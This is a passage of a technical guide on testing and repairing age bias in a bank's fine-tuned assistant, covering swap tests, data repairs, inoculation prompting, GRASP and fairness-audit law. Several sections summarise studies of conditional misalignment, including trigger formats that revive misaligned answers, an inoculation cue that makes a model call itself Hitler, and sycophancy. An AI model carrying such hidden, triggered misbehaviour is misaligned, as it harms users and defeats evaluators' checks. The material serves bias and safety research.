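| Introspection adapter | Weights | Training about 600 models | 15.8% false reports in one test | Described Contextual Optimism in some responses |
| Limited fine-tuning | Weights | Repeated short training runs | Comparison with a control model | Detected Contextual Optimism, but not its trigger |

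The bank has its own training data and weights, so it can use any of these methods. Diff Mining is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute, followed by the method of Arcuschin and colleagues, which both proposes candidates and tests them. An outside auditor with only chat access could use that method or SURF. The choice of method matters less if the bank treats every result as a candidate and checks each one with a separate swap test on new questions.

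New questions are necessary because a search selects the most striking results, and some of those will be due to chance. Suppose the bank tries 200 cues on 50 questions each, none has a real effect, and each produces ten random flips. A split of nine to one or ten to none has a probability of 2.1%, so about four of the 200 cues will show one and appear to shift the assistant's answers by at least 16 percentage points.

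Repeating the test on the same 50 questions could reproduce a chance result, particularly at temperature 0. SURF makes this problem worse because it keeps the highest-scoring prompts. On 400 new questions, the flips for a cue with no effect should divide almost evenly between the two directions, while a real effect of 16 points would be easy to detect. If the bank tests several candidates in this final round, it should apply Holm's correction and compare each candidate with its own paraphrase baseline.

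## Removing the correlation and testing again

The bank now has good evidence that its assistant relies on age because of its fine-tuning records. It can change the records, or keep them and change how the model learns from them. Either way, it has to train a new model and test it again, because the new model may still have the old fault in a form that is harder to detect, or may have a different one.

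### Rebalancing the records

The most direct repair is to break the link between age and complexity in the data. The bank could do this in four ways.

| Training data | Complex: over 60 / 60 or under | Simple: over 60 / 60 or under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 4,500 / 500 | 500 / 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Cut every group to the size of the smallest | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 2,000 |
| Collect 8,000 more conflict cases | 4,500 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 4,500 | 18,000 |
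| Count each conflict case nine times | 4,500 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 4,500 | 10,000, weighted as 18,000 |
| Copy every record with the stated age swapped | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 20,000 |

In the toy model, each of these repairs lowers the first push on the age weight from 0.4 to zero, and the weight stays at zero throughout training.

Cutting the data is simple but discards 8,000 good replies. Weighting keeps them all, but the bank still has only 1,000 different conflict cases. If the model memorises those one by one, as in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, giving each one nine times the weight won't teach it the right rule. New conflict cases would help more, but someone has to find or write 8,000 of them.

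Copying takes little work, because a program can change "I am 67" to "I am 31" and keep the reply, but it breaks the link only for the cue it edits. If 90% of the messages that mention a passbook got the reply "see an adviser" before copying, 90% still do afterwards. The other three repairs sort records by the customer's real age, so they also break the link with "passbook", as long as customers of the same age use the word equally often in simple and complex questions.

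In the maths-grading experiment by Matton and colleagues, models fine-tuned on balanced data followed the user's mistaken opinion far less often. This is the closest evidence that rebalancing works when the correlation involves a fact about the user.

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested data repairs on records of people, not messages from users. They turned census, criminal justice and credit-card records into short texts and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B to predict income, reoffending or missed payments. Before fine-tuning, they applied one of three repairs: using the phi coefficient to adjust correlations in the data, removing the parts of other features that predict the attribute, or replacing the recorded attribute with an estimate. On average, the repairs shrank the gaps between groups by about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

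These averages combine very different outcomes. On the criminal justice records, adjusting the correlations cut the racial gap in GPT-4o mini's favourable predictions from 43 percentage points to 12, with almost no loss in prediction quality. On the credit-card records, removing the age-related parts of other features cut Qwen's age gap from 2.2 points to 0.4, but mainly because the model had almost stopped distinguishing between customers. Its average recall, the share of each kind of customer it identified correctly, was 50.5%, compared with 50% for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

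The study measured group gaps, not reliance, and group gaps depend heavily on the test set. In separate tests of models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned, Li and colleagues found that the gap in favourable predictions was more than twice as large on people drawn at random as on a set with equal numbers of each group and outcome. They conclude that balanced test sets make a model look fairer than it is. However, a larger gap on ordinary data doesn't have to mean more reliance. Assistant A ignores age, but its gap is zero on balanced questions and 80 points on the bank's usual ones. The swap test avoids this problem because both versions of a question have the same right answer.

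### Ties in preference data

A developer who trains on preferences can add ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. The developer picks the winner at random, so the feature no longer predicts which reply wins. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out which ties help most under DPO. In a simplified model, the strength of a tie's correction is proportional to

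tanh(|*m*|/2),

where *m* is the difference between the rewards that the trained model implicitly gives the two replies. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent, so they chose the ties on which it had the strongest preference.

One test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's value, while features such as the age of the building only correlated with it. On test data with those correlations reversed, a model trained with 500 chosen ties was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for one trained with 500 random ties. In another test, where the better reply usually contained more emoji, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

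These features belonged to the options or replies, not to the user. The bank would need ties for customers of each age, such as two equally good replies to a pensioner, one in the advice-desk voice and one in the app voice. Moya and colleagues did not test such ties.

### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the records unchanged but adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it when the model goes into use. The bank might start each training prompt with "Customers over 60 usually need an adviser." Because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, the model should be less likely to repeat it once the instruction is removed.

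Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on a planted correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with a list of the topics it mentioned. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

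Ordinary fine-tuning made the model less accurate on the reversed reviews. The best of six inoculation instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, averaged over at least ten training runs. Stating that reviews with the ambiance label had higher scores worked better than ordering the model to give them higher scores. Similar statements about food or shoe size did much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding a sentence. Telling the finished model to ignore the topic, without changing the training prompts, made only a small difference.

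A developer can compare instructions before paying for any training. The more an instruction made the original model rely on ambiance, the better it worked as an inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90. Wichers and colleagues explain this with a rough formula:

*A* = *B* + *k*(*D* − *P*).

For the bank, *A* is the effect of age after training, when the instruction is gone. *B* is the effect in the base model with ordinary prompts, *P* is the effect in the base model when the prompt contains the instruction, and *D* is the effect that the training data lead to. The constant *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts, and it was close to 1 in their tests.

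The base model's effect was 2 points and fine-tuning raised it to 15. If the instruction alone produces an effect of 12 points, training adds only the remaining 3, and the final effect is 2 + (15 − 12) = 5 points. The instruction can be too strong as well as too weak. If it produces 20 points, the formula gives −3, so the assistant would start to favour sending younger customers to an adviser.

Inoculation can also suppress something useful. In one test, the training replies were both playful and empathetic, and inoculating the model against playfulness also stopped it from learning empathy. The bank's instruction gives the right ending for 90% of the records, so it could similarly leave the model with less to learn about complexity.

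Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, show how selective the method can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. The instruction didn't always have to name the exact cue. When a special token in the data triggered harmful behaviour, an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" also worked. But the developer still has to know what kind of fault to describe, so the method is of little use against a correlation that nobody has noticed.

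### Removing a direction from the update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, whose causal account of spurious traits appeared earlier, designed a method to correct spurious correlations that nobody has identified. The method, GRASP ("gradient projection of associated spurious patterns"), works on the updates that LoRA adds to a model's weight matrices. Each update is a sum of simple pieces, and each piece responds to one direction in the model's internal activity and produces output along another. These pairs of directions are the update's singular vectors, and the top pair belongs to the largest piece.

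1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way, right to the end.
2. For each weight matrix, find the top pair of singular vectors of the finished update, *u* for the output and *v* for the input.
3. Discard the update and train again from the start. At every step, replace the gradient *g* with *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ, which removes the part of it that lies along this pair.

The base model keeps any use it already makes of these directions, while the new training can add almost nothing along them.

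Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the top pair approximately matches the spurious trait if three assumptions hold. The trait must push the weights in the same direction in every example, varying only in strength. The task must push them in many directions, as financial advice does by covering pensions, mortgages and taxes. The trait's push must also be much stronger than the task's, which they expect when the base model would not have predicted the link between the trait and the task.

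More data reduces only one of the two sources of error in the match. The other depends on how strong the trait is and how varied the task is. If the trait's effect is four times as strong as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, this second error is at most 0.1, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1.

They tested the method on three datasets, measuring the unwanted trait on questions unrelated to the training data.

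| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted trait: ordinary training / GRASP | Task score: ordinary training / GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% / 92.3% |
| Subtly wrong medical advice | 2.7% / 0.5% misaligned answers | 2.28 / 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning posts about finance | 0.473 / 0.397 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.77 / 0.99 out of 5 |

The task scores in the first two rows measure how well the model learned the narrow harmful task, because the aim was to preserve that learning while stopping the harm from spreading. In the political test, GRASP removed just over half of the drift from the base model's 0.336. The quality of the financial advice was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning but still well below the base model's 1.69.

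None of the inoculation or GRASP experiments tested a user attribute. The bank's correlation also fits GRASP's assumptions poorly. In the bank's 1,000 conflict cases, the push towards the age rule reverses. In the toy model, the first push was 0.5 on complexity and 0.4 on age, so the strongest direction would mix the two, and blocking it would hinder both the right rule and the wrong one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions before deciding whether to remove them, and the bank would certainly need to do this.

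### Repairs that hide the fault

A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

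They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Cutting the insecure share to 20% lowered that rate only to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better. The rate with the Python format was then 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

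This is a warning against diluting a fault with unrelated good data, but it applies less to the bank's rebalancing. The recipe data contained no safe fish dishes, so the model had no examples of fish without poison. Conflict cases do give the model examples in which age and complexity don't follow the correlation. If the bank instead added 50,000 correct replies to customers of unknown age, the correlation would make up a smaller part of the data, but the new replies would provide no evidence against it.

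Inoculation has a similar weakness, because the instruction itself can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to call itself Hitler in 31% of replies to a question about its name, when the prompt used a format from the training data. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts almost eliminated this when the model was tested with an empty system prompt. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models called themselves Hitler even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording triggered the behavior.

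In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the inoculation instruction produced misaligned answers more often when another model had written the training replies (21.6%) than when GPT-4.1 had written its own (11.6%). The bank's staff wrote its training replies, so its case is closer to the first. If the bank inoculates its assistant and later adds "Be considerate towards older customers" to the system prompt, the old reliance on age could return. The restaurant-review model had a milder form of this problem. When the prompt told it to use ambiance, it relied on ambiance more than a model without inoculation did.

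### Repairs that affect something else

Training against one bias can change others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to train Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions about gender correctly. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes about people, so the attributes belonged to the people in the scenes rather than to the user. After training, average accuracy rose for every attribute they tested, including age, race and religion.

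Half of the questions describe a scene with too little information to answer them, so the right answer is some version of "unknown". On these ambiguous questions, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models, and for sexual orientation and disability in Llama. The averages don't show these losses because accuracy rose by more on the unambiguous questions.

The study has no control model trained on unrelated preferences, so the drop in accuracy might come from this kind of training in general rather than from its focus on gender. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the new mistakes followed a stereotype. Even so, the results from Paraschou and colleagues give the bank a good reason to test attributes whose correlations it didn't try to remove, and to separate clear questions from ambiguous ones.

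Another possible repair is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to different versions of a request. The bank could take the assistant's reply to a message without an age and train the assistant to give the same reply when the message says "I am 67". However, the target reply may already contain the fault.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* compares seven methods on models with planted faults. The methods generally increased sycophancy, meaning that the models agreed more often with users' wrong answers. For the methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. The models were already sycophantic, so the answers they were trained on often were too.

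For the restaurant-review correlation, however, those methods reduced the fault in half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. Training the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue reduced it in 70% of 20 runs, while matching its internal activity did so in only 30%, and neither result differs reliably from an even split. Consistency training can therefore entrench some faults, but there is no good evidence that it generally entrenches learned shortcuts. It could still leave a shortcut in place. If the assistant's reply to a message without a stated age already depends on the word "passbook", training it to repeat that reply when the age is stated would remove the effect of "I am 67" and keep the effect of "passbook".

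### What to retest

The bank can first try a repair on the model in which it planted the dog-ownership correlation, because it knows what the repair should remove there. It then applies the repair to the real data and compares the new assistant with the old one on the same tests. Suppose it chooses the easiest repair, adding a copy of every record with the stated age swapped, and gets these results. The first five rows show directional effects or interactions in percentage points, and the last two show shares of correct answers.

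| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age, the original cue | 15 | 1 |
| "Passbook" instead of "savings account", a new cue | 9 | 9 |
| Stated age, in messages laid out like the training records | 17 | 2 |
| Location, an untreated attribute | 3 | 10 |
| Age and location combined: interaction | 4 | 6 |
| Right choice between adviser and website | 88% | 91% |
| Right answer about accounts for over-60s | 96% | 70% |

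If the bank reran only its original test, it would conclude that the repair had worked. The second row shows that the assistant still responds to a word that older customers use, because the copies changed only the stated age. The bank should retest with at least one cue that it did not use in the repair.

The third row shows that the assistant passes the test for a conditional fault. The test messages should copy the layout, headings and typical phrases of the training records. If the bank had used inoculation, it would also need to test the assistant with the exact inoculation instruction, a reworded version, its opposite and the ordinary system prompts it expects to use.

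The toy model can explain why the effect of location got worse. Most older customers in the example live in the countryside, so location also predicts complexity. The copies made stated age uninformative but left location as informative as before, so training shifted weight onto location. Retesting the untreated attributes is the only way to catch this. The interaction between age and location is harder to judge, because both figures are well below what 400 questions can reliably detect. The bank would need more questions to tell whether older rural customers still get different treatment.

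The table has to include task accuracy because a model can stop relying on age by ignoring the customer's message. If the assistant sent everyone to the website, all five effects in the table would be zero, but it would answer only half of a balanced set of questions correctly. The bank should report accuracy separately for simple and complex questions and for each age group, since an average could hide a loss in one of them.

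The last row is a case where the answer should depend on age. Only people over 60 may open one of the accounts customers ask about, but the copies taught the assistant to give a 31-year-old the same answer as a 67-year-old. Leaving such questions out of the copying, or writing a correct reply for each age, fixes this.

The bank could weight its records by each customer's real age and location, which would address the effects of "passbook" and location as well as stated age. It would then need to train another model, ideally with several random seeds, and rerun every test in the table. Before looking at the results, it should decide what counts as a pass, such as an effect within 5 points of zero for every cue. It also needs new questions for the final round, because whichever of several repairs does best on the old questions will have done so partly by luck.

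## What a fairness test result does and does not show

Once a repaired assistant passes its tests, the bank will want to tell customers and regulators that the assistant treats older people fairly. "Fairly" could mean that older and younger customers get the same outcomes, that the assistant is equally accurate for both groups, or that changing a customer's age doesn't change the answer. An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail another.

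### Three measures that can disagree

Comparing outcome rates, or testing for demographic parity, requires only the bank's logs and its customers' ages. Comparing accuracy also requires the correct outcome for every question. The swap test measures how much the model relies on age, and it can use invented customers.

Suppose that once the assistant is in use, 35% of older customers and 50% of younger ones ask complex questions. The table shows how five possible assistants would perform. The last column covers only older customers' questions.

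| Assistant | Sent to an adviser: over 60 / 60 or under | Right endings: over 60 / 60 or under | Replies that change when only age changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 35% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% |
| Sends some older customers to an adviser needlessly | 50% / 50% | 85% / 100% | 15% |
| Does the same, and sends some younger customers with complex questions to the website | 50% / 35% | 85% / 85% | 25.5% |
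| Ignores age, but misses a fifth of complex questions | 28% / 40% | 93% / 90% | 0% |
| Assistant C, which uses age in opposite directions for loans and savings | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 100% |

The second assistant has equal outcome rates. Of every 100 older customers, it correctly sends the 35 with complex questions to an adviser, but it also sends 15 of the 65 with simple ones. That makes 50, the same as for younger customers. If 31-year-olds asked the same 100 questions, it would send only 35 of them. The age effect is therefore 15 percentage points, but the outcome rates don't reveal it because older and younger customers ask different questions.

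Comparing accuracy exposes the second assistant but not the third, which is wrong equally often with both groups. Its mistakes give older customers needless appointments and leave younger ones without advice they need. An auditor would notice this difference by comparing accuracy separately for simple and complex questions, a stricter standard called equalised odds. Assistant C meets even this standard, since it is right half the time for each age group on each kind of question.

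The first and fourth assistants ignore age, but their results still differ between age groups. The first, like assistant A earlier, has unequal outcome rates, which the bank could equalise only by giving some customers the wrong answer. The fourth is slightly less accurate for younger customers because they ask more of the complex questions it gets wrong.

The swap test can miss another kind of unfairness. If the assistant misreads long messages and older customers write longer ones, older customers will get worse answers. Changing "68" to "31" doesn't change the message's length, so the swap test would miss the problem, but comparing accuracy across age groups would reveal it. The bank therefore needs the swap test to learn whether the stated age changes the answer, and accuracy by group to learn who gets worse service. Outcome rates are the easiest to collect, but they don't show why groups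 differ.

### New York City's impact ratio

At least one official test relies on outcome rates. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgement in hiring or promotion. It therefore protects people whom a system assesses, not its users, and would not apply to the bank's assistant. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the test. An independent auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then its

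impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.979. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule doesn't require any test for age.

Suppose a hiring tool treats women as the second assistant treats older customers. Of the applicants, 35% of the women and 50% of the men meet the job's requirements. The tool selects every qualified applicant, plus unqualified women who make up another 15% of female applicants. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, even though sex decided the outcome for 15 in every 100 women. A tool that ignored sex and selected all the qualified applicants and no others would get a ratio of 35/50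 = 0.70. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the tool that ignored sex would look worse.

The fault would show in the ratio if equal shares of men and women were qualified. With 50% of each group qualified, the extra selections would raise the women's rate to 65% while the men's was 50%, giving a ratio of 0.77 for men. The ratio also has an advantage over a swap test because auditors normally have to calculate it from records of how the tool treated actual applicants. It therefore reflects every cue the tool responded to, including cues that nobody thought to swap.

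For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This share doesn't reflect how far above or below the median those scores are. If the median is 60, a tool could lower women's top scores from 95 to 75 without changing the ratio.

Ratios for small groups are also unreliable. In the rule's first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out this group because it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish its numbers. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's answers to common questions, says the agency has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. It also says the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although laws against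 discrimination still apply.

The law remains in force, and DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still explains how to report an employer that skips the audit. Enforcement has been weak so far. The state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The agency accepted most of the recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools because they should expect more aggressive enforcement. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors gathered all 116 published audits they knew of and described extensive difficulties in finding them and extracting the data.

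### Which differences count as faults

American officials disagree about whether an unintended gap in outcomes is a fault. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that federal guidelines on unequal hiring outcomes are unconstitutional because they made employers liable regardless of their likely intent. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that issued the guidelines, called the opinion a risk to employers. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC also planned to rescind parts of its guidelines on testing job applicants. DCWP based its calculations on those guidelines, but the formula is in the city's own rule and would remain in force without them.

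Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council voted in November 2026 to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. A company that charged one customer more because of her data would violate the ban even if average prices were equal across two groups. A swap test comes much closer to checking for such a violation than an impact ratio does.

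Someone has to decide which differences between a chatbot's answers matter, since most are not differences in prices or hiring decisions. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one candidate, irrelevant personalization, in which a model includes facts about the user in an answer that doesn't need them. They gave 13 models questions that should have the same answer for everyone, with and without a user profile covering age, job, health and other attributes. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means no needless references to the profile. Without a profile, every model scored above 99. With one, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7.

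Adding the profile affected accuracy much less, lowering it by up to 4.3% on questions adapted from standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge. Mentioning the user's job in an arithmetic answer may be irritating, but it is a less serious fault than getting the sum wrong.

A user's profile can also affect a model's advice when the model doesn't mention the profile. For 100 requests for advice, Wang, Wu and colleagues compiled the options that would be useful to each of 50 imaginary users, then counted how many each model suggested. GPT-5.4-mini, which rarely mentioned the profile needlessly, suggested 86.5% of the useful options without a profile and 46.9% with one. The options that models left out varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the user's profile and stored memories,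 its score for avoiding irrelevant personalization rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options it suggested rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Not every omission is a fault, since some users may prefer a shorter list, but users can't object to losing options they never see.

These experiments put profiles in the prompts of finished models, so they did not test the effects of fine-tuning. In a follow-up, the researchers retested 1,000 prompts that had led a model to side too readily with the user, trying each under 20 different profiles or sets of memories. They classed 5.5% of the cases as specific to a profile and 57.8% as a general tendency. A swap test comparing two users would miss most of the general tendency because both users would get the same flattery.

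### The case for adapting to the user

Giving everyone the same answer has drawbacks too. A single length, tone and level of detail tends to suit the most typical user and leave people with unusual needs worse off. A newly diagnosed patient and a specialist who ask about the same rare disease need different explanations. People often mention facts about themselves because they want the reply to take those facts into account, as a good human adviser would. Wang, Wu and colleagues accept that matching a user's mood would be irrelevant in a factual answer but may be what someone wants from a companion app. Strict uniformity can also cause errors, as when the bank's repaired assistant gave a 31-year-old the same answer about accounts for over-60s as a 67-year-old.

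This is a stronger argument for using what customers say they need than for guessing their needs from their age. "I find the website hard to use" is a good reason to offer an appointment to a customer of any age, and an assistant that responds to it has little reason to use age as well. The disagreement is about how much useful information an attribute adds when the model already has information about the person's needs. It can add a lot to a decision about a dose of sleeping medicine, but it adds nothing to the choice between the bank's two endings.

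### Who should decide

When language models make this judgement, they approve the use of far more personal information than people do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared the judgements of three people and five models on whether a fact about a user should affect the answer to a prompt, using 3,969 pairs of prompts and facts. Each person answered yes for about 20% of the pairs, and the models for 40–60%. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (an average Cohen's *κ* of 0.60, compared with 0.43), but their agreement with the people was only 0.30. A developer who gets the same verdict from several models therefore has little assurance that people would agree.

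Choosing relevant facts didn't guarantee a better answer either. When models used only the facts that most of the annotators had considered relevant, the annotators rated 45.4% of the personalised answers better than generic ones and 54.6% no better. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have judged differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that users should control what a system remembers, when it uses those facts and how they shape its replies.

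It makes sense to divide the decision about which differences are acceptable. Legislators can prohibit some uses of personal data outright, as New York did with prices. Where a question has a right answer, someone who knows the subject, such as a doctor for doses or the bank's product staff for account rules, should decide whether the user's attribute changes that answer. Users should decide about matters of taste, such as tone and length. The company shouldn't be the only judge of differences that earn it money, since many models, when a company tells them to steer a customer, will use her money worries to sell to her. Whoever decides should do so before the test, because otherwise the company could explain away any embarrassing difference as helpful adaptation.

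### Why results don't carry over to fine-tuned versions

A test result applies to one set of weights under particular conditions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, using data that the developer of the base model may never have seen. In the bank's example, the age effect was 2 points in the base model and 15 after fine-tuning, so the developer could truthfully have reported almost no effect of age on these questions. Fine-tuning may also remove a fault that an earlier test found.

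Repeating the developer's tests on the fine-tuned model would not be enough if those tests include none of the bank's questions or cues. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change in the chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of its users. The bank also needs to test the assistant again after each retraining, even on the same records, because a different random seed can produce a different effect.

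Local Law 144 handles this poorly. It requires a new audit within a year of the last one, and the audit rules don't mention retraining. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit that used other employers' data, even if those employers hired for different kinds of jobs. That is reasonable for a tool that works identically everywhere, but not for one that each employer fine-tunes on its own records.

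A base model's developer, the company that fine-tunes the model, and an outside auditor can each test for different things. The developer has full access to the base model's weights and can look for general faults, then publish the results as a baseline. Only the fine-tuning company has the training records, the real system prompt and both versions of the model, so it can count conflict cases, train a balanced control and measure what fine-tuning changed. If it fine-tunes through a commercial service, it may not get the weights, but it can still run the same swap test on both versions.

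An outside auditor can usually only query the finished product, which is enough to measure the model's reliance on user attributes but not to show that fine-tuning caused it, unless the company also provides the base model. The auditor's advantage is independence. The New York rule bars anyone who helped develop the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, from auditing it. The employer, not the vendor, must make sure that an audit takes place, although the vendor is often best able to explain a low ratio.

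### What a report should state

"We found no age bias" could describe a careful test or a very small one. A useful report contains enough detail for readers to tell the difference. The bank could report on its first assistant, before any repair, like this:

| Item | What the bank would report |
|---|---|
| Model version | Base model and version, fine-tuning data and date, system prompt, temperature and memory settings |
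| Attributes | Age (68 or 31) and location (city or countryside) |
| Cues | Age stated in the user's message, and "passbook" in place of "savings account" |
| Result for stated age | 80 of 400 answers changed, with a shift of 15 points towards an adviser for the older customer (95% interval: 11 to 19) |
| Baselines | Harmless rewording changed 56 answers, equally in both directions; the base model's age effect was 2 points |
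| Smallest detectable effect | About 6 points for age |
| Combinations | Age with location, in four versions of each question; the test would probably miss an interaction below about 13 points |
| Untested conditions | Gender, income and dialect; age in stored memory; other languages; conversations longer than one message |

The report should also state who decided that age was irrelevant to the 400 questions and how many of the questions were complex, because the mix of simple and complex questions affects the result. For example, the second assistant in the first table changes 15% of its answers to older customers' questions but only 11.5% of its answers to younger customers' questions, because it makes its mistakes on simple questions and younger customers ask fewer simple questions.

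The report should give a separate result for each cue. It should also state the smallest effect the test could detect, because a test of this size could easily miss an age effect of 3 percentage points, which would send 3,000 of every 100,000 older customers to the wrong place.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios and the number of people whose group is unknown. Readers can use the counts to work out how uncertain a ratio is, but they don't learn which version of the model produced it or whether the model's decisions would change if an applicant's group were swapped.

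The list of untested conditions should be specific. For a repaired model, the bank should also say whether it was tested with prompts that resemble the training data.
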